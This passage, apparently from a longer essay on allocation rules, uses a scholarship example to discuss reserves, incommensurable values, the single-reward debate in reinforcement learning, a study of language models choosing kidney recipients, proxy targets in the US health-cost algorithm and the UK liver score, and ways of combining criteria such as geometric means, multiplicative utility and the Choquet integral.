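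Reserves can waste units too. In a version of the simplest example from *Efficient, Fair, and Incentive-Compatible Healthcare Rationing* (Aziz and Brandl, 2021), a hospital has one unit reserved for the elderly and one for hospital staff. An elderly nurse qualifies for both and has top priority for each, while her retired neighbour qualifies only as elderly. If the hospital gives the nurse the unit for the elderly, the neighbour gets nothing and the staff unit goes unused. If it gives her the staff unit, it can treat both patients. Aziz and Brandl devised a rule that respects eligibility and each category's priorities and always serves as many eligible patients as possible.

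A reserve can produce low total scores even when every unit goes to someone. Suppose one applicant scores 100 for achievement and 0 for need, another scores the reverse, and two more score 90 on both. The foundation's rule picks the first two, whose scores total 100 on each criterion, although the other two would total 180. A foundation that wants one outstanding scholar and one student in great hardship will accept that, but one that only wanted to avoid arguing about weights has given up a lot on both criteria.

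The foundation's stated purpose doesn't require it to reserve a scholarship for any group or to consider who else wins when judging an applicant, so a single ranking is enough. If its trustees later decide that at least one scholarship a year must go to someone in severe hardship, they will need an objective that scores pairs of recipients.

### Values without a common measure

Whether incommensurable values rule out a single ranking depends on what "incommensurable" means. In their 2020 paper, Pathak and colleagues write that such values cannot be compared. The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes values that cannot be compared from values that lack a common unit. People have no common unit for kindness and punctuality, but they can still see that a very kind colleague who is sometimes late is better than a cruel one who is always on time.

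Under Joseph Raz's test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), two options are incommensurable if neither is better and something could be better than one of them without being better than the other. Suppose the trustees think that neither A nor D is the better candidate, then learn that A is slightly poorer than they had thought, so A's need is 12, not 10. If A and D had been exactly tied, this would put A ahead. Most people would not feel that it does, and if they are right, A and D were incommensurable rather than tied.

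Raz concluded that in such cases neither option is better and the two are not equal, so reason does not settle the choice. Chang argues that they can still be comparable, in a fourth relation she calls being "on a par". She starts with a much weaker version of D, whom A clearly beats, and improves that applicant little by little until the result is D. One tiny improvement seems unlikely to make two comparable people incomparable, so A and D should be comparable as well. John Broome proposes instead that the comparison is vague, much as it can be vague whether someone is bald.

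If Raz or Chang is right, a single number for each applicant can't fully describe their merit, because a number can only be higher than, lower than or equal to another. The foundation can still write a function, because any transitive set of judgments over finitely many options, however many gaps it has, extends to a complete ranking that keeps every judgment already made. There are usually many such rankings, and merit does not determine which to use. The trustees have to adopt one, or perhaps draw lots between applicants whom their judgments don't rank.

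The trustees also have reason to stick to the rule they adopt. Suppose that one year they choose D over the slightly poorer A, and the next year they choose an applicant exactly like the original A over one exactly like D. Each choice is permissible if the candidates are incommensurable. But the foundation could have funded the poorer A, whom it considers the better of the two As, and the applicant like D. The waste argument therefore still holds if the candidates are incommensurable, but the trustees can't claim that D won because D had more merit. To be honest in a letter to A, they would have to say that their judgment of merit left the matter open and that they settled it by a rule.

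### The dispute over a single reward

Machine-learning researchers have had a similar argument about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest total of a numerical reward. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further, proposing that maximising reward could account for intelligence. They accepted that agents may have several objectives but thought a single reward could represent weighted combinations of them.

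*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies that an agent should receive a vector, with a separate number for each objective. The paper points out that a weighted sum can never select some of the best available compromises, as happened with B. It adds that no single number can represent a lexicographic order, in which one criterion has absolute priority and the next only breaks ties.

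A single number doesn't have to be a weighted sum. It can be each option's worst score, and that rule selects B. No single number can represent a lexicographic order when the criteria vary continuously, but one can when there are finitely many options. For example, with whole-number scores from 0 to 100, multiplying achievement by 101 and adding need gives achievement absolute priority.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions that goals must meet for one reward to express them. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under uncertainty, and together they guarantee a function whose expected value ranks every gamble. Two of these four are completeness and transitivity. The other two, and a fifth condition about time, exclude some aims that an allocator might reasonably have.

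| Condition | What it requires | An aim that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | A preference for x over y persists when each is mixed with the same third outcome at the same odds | Preferring a coin toss between two equal claimants to simply picking one |
| Continuity | If x is better than y and y better than z, some gamble between x and z is exactly as good as y | Absolute priority for achievement, when outcomes are uncertain |
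| Temporal indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories may shrink the preference between them but cannot reverse it | Alternating awards between north and south |

The last condition allows the program to calculate its reward from the latest step alone. If the foundation wants to alternate between north and south, it will want a northern award after a southern one but not after another northern one, so an award to the north cannot have a fixed value. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves more generally that some tasks have no reward of this kind, and gives efficient methods for checking whether a particular task has one. Designers can often avoid the problem by giving the program a running tally of past awards, but someone has to notice that it needs one.

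This dispute overlaps with the philosophical one on completeness. Bowling and colleagues distinguish being indifferent between two outcomes from having no preference at all, and cite Chang on justice and mercy. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that encoding a goal as a reward excludes incomparable and incommensurable values from it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore holds that the truth of the hypothesis depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

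For allocation, the disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Vamplew and colleagues also want the agent to maximise some measure of utility that captures the desired trade-offs, but they want it to apply that measure to separate scores so that it can adapt quickly when the goals change, without relearning everything. This is good advice for the foundation, which should keep each applicant's three scores on file as well as the total.

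### Leaving merit undefined

A designer might hope to avoid all this by giving the files to a language model and asking which candidate should win. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two patients who needed the same kidney, based on descriptions of each, without saying how to weigh one attribute against another. They then compared the models' answers with people's answers from earlier experiments.

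One set of 14 patient pairs varied age, drinking before diagnosis and number of dependents. Nine pairs differed in only one attribute, and the other five involved trade-offs. Each model went through the set 60 times. The models mostly agreed with people in preferring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They disagreed about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer of them, the opposite of what most people chose.

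People were also much more divided than the models. About 17 percent of human answers went against the majority choice, while the models' rates ranged from 0.24 percent for Llama 3.3 to 6.19 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some of this gap is expected because the study compared many people with repeated answers from each model. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a hospital would consult a single model repeatedly. When flipping a coin was added as an option, people chose it regularly and the models hardly ever did.

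Another experiment shows the hidden trade-offs most clearly. It used eight patient profiles, each young or old, a rare or frequent drinker, and otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission. The researchers gave each model all 28 possible pairs 30 times and compared its choices with those of 289 people. People generally put age before drinking, but they could choose an older patient over a younger one who drank frequently and had skin cancer in remission. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the rare drinker over the frequent one, whatever their ages and health.

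Nobody had told these models to give age or sobriety absolute priority. A hospital that switched from DeepSeek to Llama would have changed its definition of merit from youth to sobriety without anyone there deciding to. The scenarios leave out medical compatibility and much else, and the human answers came mainly from Western populations. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may rank the patients differently. If they do, a software update could also change the trade-offs a hospital makes, which should concern it.

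Training on human decisions helped, up to a point. The researchers trained four smaller models on 30 choices from each of 132 people, 3,960 in all, and tested them on ten further choices from each person. The best model's accuracy rose from 58 to 77 percent without the coin toss as an option, and from 45 to 66 percent with it. However, more than 60 percent of the trained models' coin tosses came where the person had made a definite choice. A simple decision tree fitted to the same data did about as well as the best language model, reaching 78 percent without the coin toss and 64 percent with it, and people who object to the tree can read its rules.

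## Choosing measures that stand for the criteria

The foundation gave A a score of 10 for need and D a score of 90, but need can't be measured directly. Someone had to decide whose money to count, over what period and from which records, and what to enter when a family left the question blank. If the foundation chose household income from last year's tax return, the program that ranks the applicants uses only that figure to measure their need.

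### Three ways a measure can be wrong

One year's income is a noisy measure of need, because a builder may have had an unusually bad year or a shopkeeper an unusually good one. Over many families, such errors average out to zero. An error of a few points could reverse the order of C and D, who score 85 and 90 for need, but it would not bring A close to them. Extreme scores also tend to exaggerate how far an applicant's true need is from the average. If true need varies among applicants as much as the errors do, and both follow bell curves, the best estimate of an applicant's true need is halfway between the measured score and the average. With an average of 60, someone who scores 90 probably has a true need of about 75. Averaging income over several years of tax returns would reduce the noise.

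A measure can also be biased for some groups. If self-employed parents can understate their income and employees can't, the children of the self-employed will look needier than classmates who are just as poor. More years of tax returns won't help, because the same parents will understate their income every year. The foundation needs a second source, such as bank records, to estimate how much they understate it and correct for that.

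Finally, a measure can be accurate but measure the wrong thing. A family may report its income to the penny and still be in hardship because of debts or the cost of caring for a disabled child. The foundation could check every return against bank records and find no mistake, but it would have to collect different information to identify the hardship.

The last two errors can look alike. If debt is more common in one town than another, accurate income figures will understate need in that town, just as inflated ones would. But the errors have different remedies, and different tests reveal them. A 2019 conference abstract, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions*, distinguishes between them when it traces an American medical algorithm's bias to the choice of what to predict rather than to faulty measurement. Selecting only the highest scores makes any of these errors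 worse.

### The algorithm that predicted health costs

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues in October 2019, examined a widely used commercial algorithm for choosing patients for these programmes. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

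The researchers had records from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims to score patients. Those above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The researchers also had diagnoses, laboratory results and actual costs, so they could check how healthy patients with a given score were.

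At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than White patients with the same score. These differences would not have appeared if the same score had meant the same level of health for both groups.

The algorithm did not use race as an input. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year, and it did so about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of spending understated how ill Black patients were. Everyone in the data had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point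 to other obstacles to care, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors.

To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This figure is a better measure of the disparity than of what a new algorithm would achieve, because the swaps relied on illnesses recorded in the year the algorithm was meant to predict and only ever replaced White patients with Black ones.

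In a second, more practical comparison, the researchers trained three algorithms in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only the target. They then compared the 3 percent of patients each one ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
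| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm did reasonably well at finding patients who ranked high on the other two outcomes, so a developer could have defended any of them on accuracy. But predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. It also lowered the group's share of total spending by 4.4 percentage points, which might matter to a hospital that ran the programme only to save money.

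Doctors did little to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. The share would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if it had chosen the patients with the most predicted illness from the same score bands.

The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with equal scores. Together they changed only the target, to one that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. In 2019 they planned to include such improvements in a later version, and the researchers hoped other companies would follow.

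The study has since become a standard reference on choosing targets. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* (2024), Narayanan, Wang and colleagues call it a classic and use the term "target-construct mismatch" for a gap between what a model predicts and what its designers care about. They complain that people outside technical circles still look for unfairness mainly in the list of inputs. The health algorithm would have passed that check because it did not use race as an input.

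The health systems also assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from the programme. Measuring illness better wouldn't test that assumption, which was wrong in the case of the New York reminders.

### The UK liver score

The UK's Transplant Benefit Score was meant to measure benefit directly. Since March 2018 it has ranked most adults on the national waiting list for livers from donors who died after brain injury. According to the British Liver Trust, the National Health Service chose to give priority to patients who would gain the most life from the transplant (the highest w₁ − w₀, in the earlier notation). It also considered giving priority to the sickest patients (the lowest w₀) or to those likely to live longest after surgery (the highest w₁).

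When a liver becomes available, the algorithm uses 7 facts about the donor and 21 about each patient to predict the patient's survival with that liver and without a transplant. It subtracts the second from the first, and the patient with the highest result gets the offer. But it counts survival only over the next five years. If the predictions were certain, the score in years would be

min(w₁, 5) − min(w₀, 5)

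where min takes the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose a 62-year-old would live one year without a transplant and 13 with it, while a 30-year-old would live three years without and 38 with. The younger patient would gain 35 years and the older one 12. Under the five-year limit, the younger patient's score is 5 − 3 = 2 and the older patient's is 5 − 1 = 4, so the liver goes to the older patient.

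Real predictions follow this pattern. At Edinburgh's transplant unit, patients aged 60 or over were no sicker on the usual severity scores than those aged 25 to 49. The algorithm's median predicted survival without a transplant was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. With a transplant, the predictions were almost the same, 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger, because they stop at five years (1,826 days) and most recipients live that long. The algorithm therefore gave the older group a median score nearly twice as high.

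This also means that the score barely measures what its designers wanted. If w₁ is about the same for everyone, ranking patients by w₁ − w₀ is much like ranking them from lowest w₀ to highest. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the algorithm mostly measures need, although its supporters had presented survival after transplant as the main reason to adopt it. The developers chose five years because they lacked data for longer periods. A patient group warned in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the five-year limit would undervalue the years younger patients stood to gain.

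The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger people were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. The Edinburgh figures suggest that many younger patients could reach a competitive score, but only when their disease had become very severe. A liver specialist therefore probably went too far in telling the *Financial Times* in 2023 that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill.

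Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) added liver cancer to the records of simulated patients with chronic liver disease, and report the results in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to *The Lancet*. Adding cancer made patients less likely to be offered a liver, because the algorithm predicted that they would live longer without a transplant if they had cancer. In the scheme's first three years, excluding its suspension during the pandemic, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. They were 1.58 times as likely as other patients with chronic liver disease to leave the waiting list because they had died or deteriorated (95 percent confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06).

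One likely cause is that the developers fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, using different sources of data. Each model might have been reasonable for its own group, but calculating benefit by subtraction and then ranking all patients together treated the two models' predictions as comparable. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* used a single model for both groups and found that average survival without a transplant was always lower with cancer. Most patients with cancer also gained less from a transplant over five years, between 0.12 and 1.96 years compared with 2.48 to 3.45 for most others. This was largely because their livers worked better at the time of the operation. Five-year benefit might therefore justify giving cancer patients lower priority on average, but it is indefensible for a rule to treat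 cancer as if it improved survival.

The scheme has probably still saved lives. Narayanan and colleagues accept follow-up studies that found fewer deaths than under the old system, but suspect the improvement came from better assessment of need and the move from regional to national sharing. The longer record is less clear. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025), the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list ranged from 6 to 12 percent after the change, compared with 10 to 11 percent before it. Survival one year after surgery did not differ significantly.

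The service updated the score's estimates in October 2022, which corrected the bias against cancer patients but kept the five-year limit. A formal review followed in 2025. *NLOS*, a response from PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic bile-duct disease, describes draft recommendations for a score based on need. The score might include quality of life and would not use age without adjustment. Patients would also get an appeals process and a tool for calculating their own priority. The charity complains that some changes had still not happened more than five years after they were agreed.

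Derek Manas, the service's medical director for transplantation, announced that the review was complete and would move to implementation (Manas (2025), *Medical Director Bulletin*, December and January issue). The scheme was therefore still in use at the start of 2026 and had not yet been redesigned. If the redesign follows the draft, the service will openly adopt the purpose that the score already mostly served.

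### Outcomes left out of the comparison

Designers often defend a program by showing that it outperforms the people it would replace. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares a model with American judges, who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail, and estimates that the model could reduce crime by released defendants without jailing more people. But a judge may also care how violent a crime would be, whether a defendant would lose a job in jail, or whether jail falls more heavily on one race. Results that matter to the decision maker but are left out of the comparison are called omitted payoffs. A judge who gives up some accuracy on crime to do better on them has not necessarily made a mistake.

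Suppose the foundation's trustees choose 100 students over several years, of whom 60 graduate and 50 come from families in severe hardship. A program trained to predict graduation would have chosen 68 graduates but only 20 students in severe hardship. If the trustees value helping a student in hardship as much as v graduates, in addition to any degree the student earns, their choices are worth 60 + 50v and the program's 68 + 20v. The program does better only if v is below 8/30, or about 0.27, and the trustees can't tell whether it is from the graduation figures alone.

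A fairer test holds the other payoff fixed. If the program can also choose 50 students in severe hardship and still get more than 60 graduates, its selection is better whatever the value of v. Kleinberg and colleagues ran checks of this kind, and the gains remained when they looked at violent crime and racial disparities. These checks make their case much stronger than a gain on one outcome would, but they can't show what happens to a payoff that nobody recorded.

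Liver allocation raises the same difficulty. Some patients thought the score particularly unfair because younger people were often born with liver disease, while older people more often developed it through drinking or other habits. Some donors might prefer to help people in their own community. A health service may have good reasons to reject both considerations, but showing that the algorithm saves more years of life would not persuade someone who cares about them.

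### Checks before the columns are final

A designer can start by training the same model on several plausible targets, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. The foundation could use its past applicants to predict graduation within five years, graduation within eight years, and courses passed in the first two years. If the models all rank the same students highest, the choice of target hardly matters. If the models are about equally accurate but rank different students highest, the trustees should choose the target that best fits the purpose they wrote down. A five-year target, for instance, would count a part-time student who graduates in seven years as a failure, much as the liver score ignores the later decades of a young patient's life.

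The next check is whether equal scores mean equal merit across groups. In symbols, for a score R and a measure of merit Y, it asks whether

E[Y | R = r, group 1] = E[Y | R = r, group 2]

that is, whether people in both groups with score r have the same merit on average. Y should be as close as possible to the criterion itself and must not simply be the target again. The health algorithm passed when Y was cost and failed when Y was illness. The foundation could interview a random sample of families with similar need scores about their debts and care costs, then compare the self-employed with employees. A small sample may miss a real gap, so finding no difference among twenty families would be little reassurance.

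Averages can hide absurd predictions about individuals. Attia and colleagues found such predictions by changing one fact about a simulated patient and watching the score. Designers can do this without understanding the model's internals, and so can the people it ranks, if they have a calculator for the score. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, used a web application that a surgeon's team had built to discover how much her age counted against her.

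Last, the designer should list the parts of the criteria that no column records. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient charities asked for quality of life to count in liver offers, and the later draft review agreed that good tools for measuring it in this setting were lacking. That is a real obstacle, but leaving quality of life out gives it a weight of zero, which hardly anyone would defend. The foundation's list might begin like this.

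| Criterion | Column | What nobody measured |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | School marks | Work done while caring for a relative or holding a job |
| Expected gain | Predicted chance of graduating within five years, with and without the award | Later graduation, and what a student learns without finishing |
| Need | Household income last year | Debts, care costs, and parents who refuse to contribute |

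The foundation could add a question about debts to next year's form. To learn about later graduation, it would have to start now and keep in touch with both winners and rejected applicants for longer than five years.

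## Choosing how the criteria combine

Even if the foundation's three columns measured its criteria perfectly, the trustees would still need a rule for combining the scores. Most people would average them, which gives the scholarships to C and D. Other standard rules result in different pairs from the same scores, even when every criterion counts equally.

### Averages and the worst score

A weighted sum gives a candidate with scores x₁, …, xₙ a total of

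w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the weights w add up to 1. It allows full compensation at a constant rate. With equal weights, a point of need makes up for a lost point of achievement, whether the candidate has 10 points of need or 90. A trails B by 54 points on need but still finishes ahead, because A's leads on the other two criteria add up to 57.

The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead:

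(x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

Here, how much a rise in one score makes up for a fall in another depends on the candidate's current scores. For A, with 90 for gain and 10 for need, a small rise in need makes up for a fall in gain nine times as large. For C, with 25 for gain and 85 for need, it makes up for a fall only about 0.3 times as large. A score of zero on any criterion makes the whole result zero.

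The minimum, min(x₁, …, xₙ), allows no compensation, since only a candidate's worst score counts.

| Applicant | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 44.1 | 10 |
| B | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| C | 70 | 59.7 | 25 |
| D | 66.7 | 63.2 | 40 |

The arithmetic mean picks C and D, while the other two rules pick B and D. All three belong to a family of generalised means,

((x₁^p + … + xₙ^p)/n)^(1/p)

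where p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, p close to 0 the geometric mean, and a very large negative p the minimum. *Inequality Adjustment Criteria for the Human Development Index* (2010) discusses such means as a way to penalise uneven scores. As p falls from 1, C and D keep winning until it reaches about 0.39, when B overtakes C.

These rules also require different things of the scales. A weighted sum requires a common unit, so that a point of need can be compared with a point of achievement, but zero can lie anywhere. If the foundation added 50 to everyone's need, the arithmetic mean would rank the applicants as before. The geometric mean would now pick A and B, because A's need would be 60 and no longer close to zero. The geometric mean requires a true zero on every scale but no common unit, since doubling everyone's need multiplies every result by the same factor and leaves the ranking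 unchanged. The minimum requires only that levels be comparable, so that the trustees can say whether 40 for achievement is worse than 64 for need.

### Why a weighted sum never puts B first

No set of weights can rank B first in a weighted sum because, as shown earlier, a weighted average of the scores of A, C and D beats B's score on every criterion. B could still win the second scholarship. With weights of 10 percent for achievement, 50 for gain and 40 for need, D scores 75, B 64, A 58.5 and C 56.5. An applicant with equal scores on all three criteria would need about 67 on each for some set of weights to rank them first against A, C and D.

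This is fair if a point is worth the same at every level, because B then has less to offer than the best of the others. If a point's worth depends on the level, the mistake is adding the raw scores. Adding the logarithms of the scores puts B first and gives the same ranking as the geometric mean. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 10 to 20 is worth as much as a rise from 40 to 80.

### When the criteria can be added

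The general condition for an additive rule is mutual preferential independence. Suppose two candidates have the same score on some criteria and differ on the rest. The condition requires that which of them is better should not depend on the scores they share, and this has to hold for every way of dividing the criteria. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, trace the result to Gerard Debreu's work of 1960 and a 1976 book by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. With three or more criteria, and some technical assumptions such as continuity, preferences fit a sum of the form

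v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

if and only if they meet the condition. With two criteria, the sum requires a slightly different condition on trade-offs.

The foundation's purpose violates the assumption that the criteria contribute independently, because the value of a gain depends on the student's need. One formula that fits the purpose and gives some credit for past work is half the achievement score plus gain × need/100. Suppose applicant X scores 80 for achievement and 40 for gain, and applicant Y scores 40 for achievement and 90 for gain.

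| Need of both applicants | X | Y | Better applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 | 29 | X |
| 90 | 76 | 101 | Y |

No additive rule can match both rows. Since X and Y have the same need, its contribution cancels out of the comparison, so a sum that ranks X above Y in the first row must also do so in the second.

One remedy is for the foundation to replace gain and need with a single criterion, gain × need/100, and add it to half the achievement score. D then scores 83, B 73, C 71.3 and A 56.5.

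Passing the test of preferential independence is not enough to justify the way people usually build additive scores. Smith and Dyer imagine someone who values a life at

q × √l × u(c)

where q is quality of health from 0.2 to 1, l is years of life up to 50, and u(c) depends on yearly consumption. These preferences are mutually preferentially independent, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. But suppose an analyst asks which quality of health is halfway between 0.2 and 1. The person will naturally answer 0.6, although the correct midpoint for the additive form is about 0.447. If the analyst asks about each criterion in the same way, the result will be a sum of quality and the square root of years, which is the wrong formula.

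The mistaken sum can rank outcomes absurdly. If consumption is fixed, and quality and the square root of years are each scaled from 0 to 1 and weighted equally, perfect health for zero years scores 0.5. That is higher than the score for twenty years at a quality of 0.4, which is about 0.44.

The analyst overlooked a second condition, difference independence, which requires an improvement on one criterion to be worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Better health is worth more to someone with longer to live, so the condition fails here. Smith and Dyer recommend checking both conditions and note that many published applications mention only the first or neither. In one case, analysts for the US Air Force used an additive function with 134 attributes to compare 43 proposed systems, and described their method only as standard decision analysis.

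### Criteria that reinforce each other

Keeney and Raiffa's multiplicative utility function allows combinations of criteria to be worth more or less than their parts. With each score uᵢ on a scale from 0 to 1, it defines the overall utility U by

1 + kU = (1 + k k₁u₁)(1 + k k₂u₂) … (1 + k kₙuₙ)

Each constant kᵢ is the utility of a candidate who has the best score on criterion i and the worst on all the others. The remaining constant, k, makes the utility of a candidate with the best score on every criterion equal to 1.

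Suppose the trustees set each kᵢ at 0.2. Excellence on one criterion alone is then worth 0.2. The three constants add up to 0.6, so the other 0.4 comes from doing well on several criteria together, and k is about 2.81.

| Applicant | Multiplicative utility |
|---|---|
| C | 0.581 |
| D | 0.559 |
| B | 0.539 |
| A | 0.512 |

B moves ahead of A, but C and D still win. A high score on one criterion makes up for less of a low score on another than it would in a weighted sum, though a zero on one criterion doesn't make the total zero. As the constants shrink, the rule approaches the geometric mean, and B takes C's scholarship once each constant is below about 0.05. If the constants add up to 1, k is zero and the function becomes a weighted sum. If they add up to more than 1, k is negative and the criteria partly duplicate one another.

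The function was designed for choices under uncertainty, where the trustees compare gambles by their average utility. Its scales must therefore reflect the trustees' attitudes to risk, and its constants depend on what they count as the best and worst levels. Adding utilities in this setting requires a stronger kind of independence, which *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* defines by indifference between certain pairs of gambles. For example, the trustees might choose between two coin tosses, with need at zero in both. The first yields a student with 100 for both achievement and gain, or one with zero for both. The second yields a student with 100 for achievement only, or one with 100 for gain only. If utilities are additive, the two tosses are equally good. With the constants at 0.2, the trustees prefer the first toss because it could yield a student with both qualities.

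The multiplicative form makes all the criteria complements or all of them substitutes. The Choquet integral, named after the French mathematician Gustave Choquet, can treat each group of criteria differently. It assigns a value μ to every set of criteria, from 0 for the empty set to 1 for the full set. To score a candidate, arrange the scores from lowest to highest as x₍₁₎, …, x₍ₙ₎, set x₍₀₎ to zero, and add up

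(x₍ᵢ₎ − x₍ᵢ₋₁₎) × μ(Sᵢ)

for i from 1 to n, where Sᵢ is the set of criteria from the i-th in that order upwards.

This flexibility requires someone to supply 2ⁿ − 2 values, which is 6 for three criteria and 1,022 for ten, according to *Robust stochastic sorting with interacting criteria hierarchically structured* (2020). Most applications therefore allow only pairs of criteria to interact, which reduces the number to 54 for ten criteria. *BACQ* (2024), a proposal for benchmarking quantum computers, gives a readable version of this simpler rule. The rule starts from a weighted sum and adds the lower of two scores where both have to be high, or the higher where one high score is enough.

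For the foundation, gain and need belong together. It could give each criterion a weight of 0.2 and put the remaining 0.4 on the lower of gain and need:

0.2 × achievement + 0.2 × gain + 0.2 × need + 0.4 × min(gain, need)

D then scores 68, B 64, C 52 and A 43. An extra point of gain adds 0.6 to D's score, because D's gain is lower than their need, and 0.2 to A's, because A's gain is much higher than their need. If two examination papers test nearly the same skill, part of the weight should go on the higher mark instead, so that a student doesn't get full credit twice for that skill.

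The rule compares scores on different criteria directly, so all of them must be on one scale. *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria* (2019) calls this a strong assumption that limits the method's use. In *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales*, Labreuche and Grabisch (2008) propose fixing two levels on every criterion, one completely unacceptable and one perfectly satisfactory, and measuring everything else between them. The trustees could then find μ by judging imaginary candidates. In the formula above, someone perfect on gain and need but unacceptable on achievement scores 0.8 of the maximum, while someone perfect on gain alone scores 0.2. If the trustees find that contrast too strong, they can change the formula before they use it.

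Even a model with one fixed set of values for μ may be too simple. *As simple as possible but not simpler in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2019) describes a university dean who ranks students by their marks in mathematics and physics. Above a mark of 25, the dean cares more about physics and wants students to do well in both subjects. Below 25, mathematics matters more, and a higher mark in one subject can partly make up for a lower mark in the other. A fixed set of values cannot express these preferences, so the researchers let the values vary with the level of the marks. Few scholarship committees could answer enough questions to justify such a model.

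### The Human Development Index

In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme replaced an arithmetic mean with a geometric one in its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by life expectancy, schooling and income. The index puts each on a scale from 0 to 1. With L, S and Y for the three scores, Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, gives the formulas as

Before 2010: (L + S + Y)/3

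Since 2010: (L × S × Y)^(1/3)

The old formula treated its three components as perfect substitutes, so a higher income score could make up for any fall in the life expectancy score, point for point. Herrero, Martínez and Villar (2010), in *Improving the Measurement of Human Development*, were among those who proposed the geometric mean.

Martin Ravallion, then director of the World Bank's research group, objected to the new formula's trade-offs. In VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, he calculated how much extra income would make up for a lost year of life expectancy. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the index, it was $0.51 per person a year, less than 0.3 percent of average income. A government that raised yearly income by 52 cents per person and cut life expectancy by a year would therefore have improved the country's score. The new formula lowered the value placed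 on longevity in all but eight of 169 countries.

The same property that put A last among the applicants causes this. A country might score 0.01 for income and 0.40 for longevity. If its income score rises to 0.02, its longevity score can fall to 0.20 without lowering the index, because the product stays the same. Under the old formula, the same rise would have offset a fall in longevity of only 0.01. More generally, with the scales unchanged, the switch multiplies the income value of a year of life by Y/L. That value therefore falls in any country that scores lower on income than on longevity, and it falls most in very poor countries.

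Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, estimated the index's implied value of extra schooling at many times its economic return.

Francisco Rodriguez defended the Human Development Index for the UN Development Programme. According to Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Rodriguez called it incorrect even to calculate monetary trade-offs, yet criticised the old formula for holding its trade-offs constant. Ravallion has the stronger argument, because any smooth index that rises with both income and longevity implies a rate of exchange between them, whether or not its designers calculate it.

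But better trade-offs don't guarantee better rankings. Ravallion preferred an alternative index from a family that Satya Chakravarty had developed. Zambrano (2017), in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, agrees that those indices have more sensible trade-offs, but finds that the Human Development Index ranks countries more sensibly. The foundation should therefore check both what a point of need is worth to each of A, B, C and D and whether it can defend the resulting order of applicants.

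### Absolute priorities and pass marks

A lexicographic rule ranks the criteria by priority, and x beats y if x scores higher on the first criterion where they differ. If achievement comes first, C and A win; if gain comes first, A and D win; and if need comes first, D and C win.

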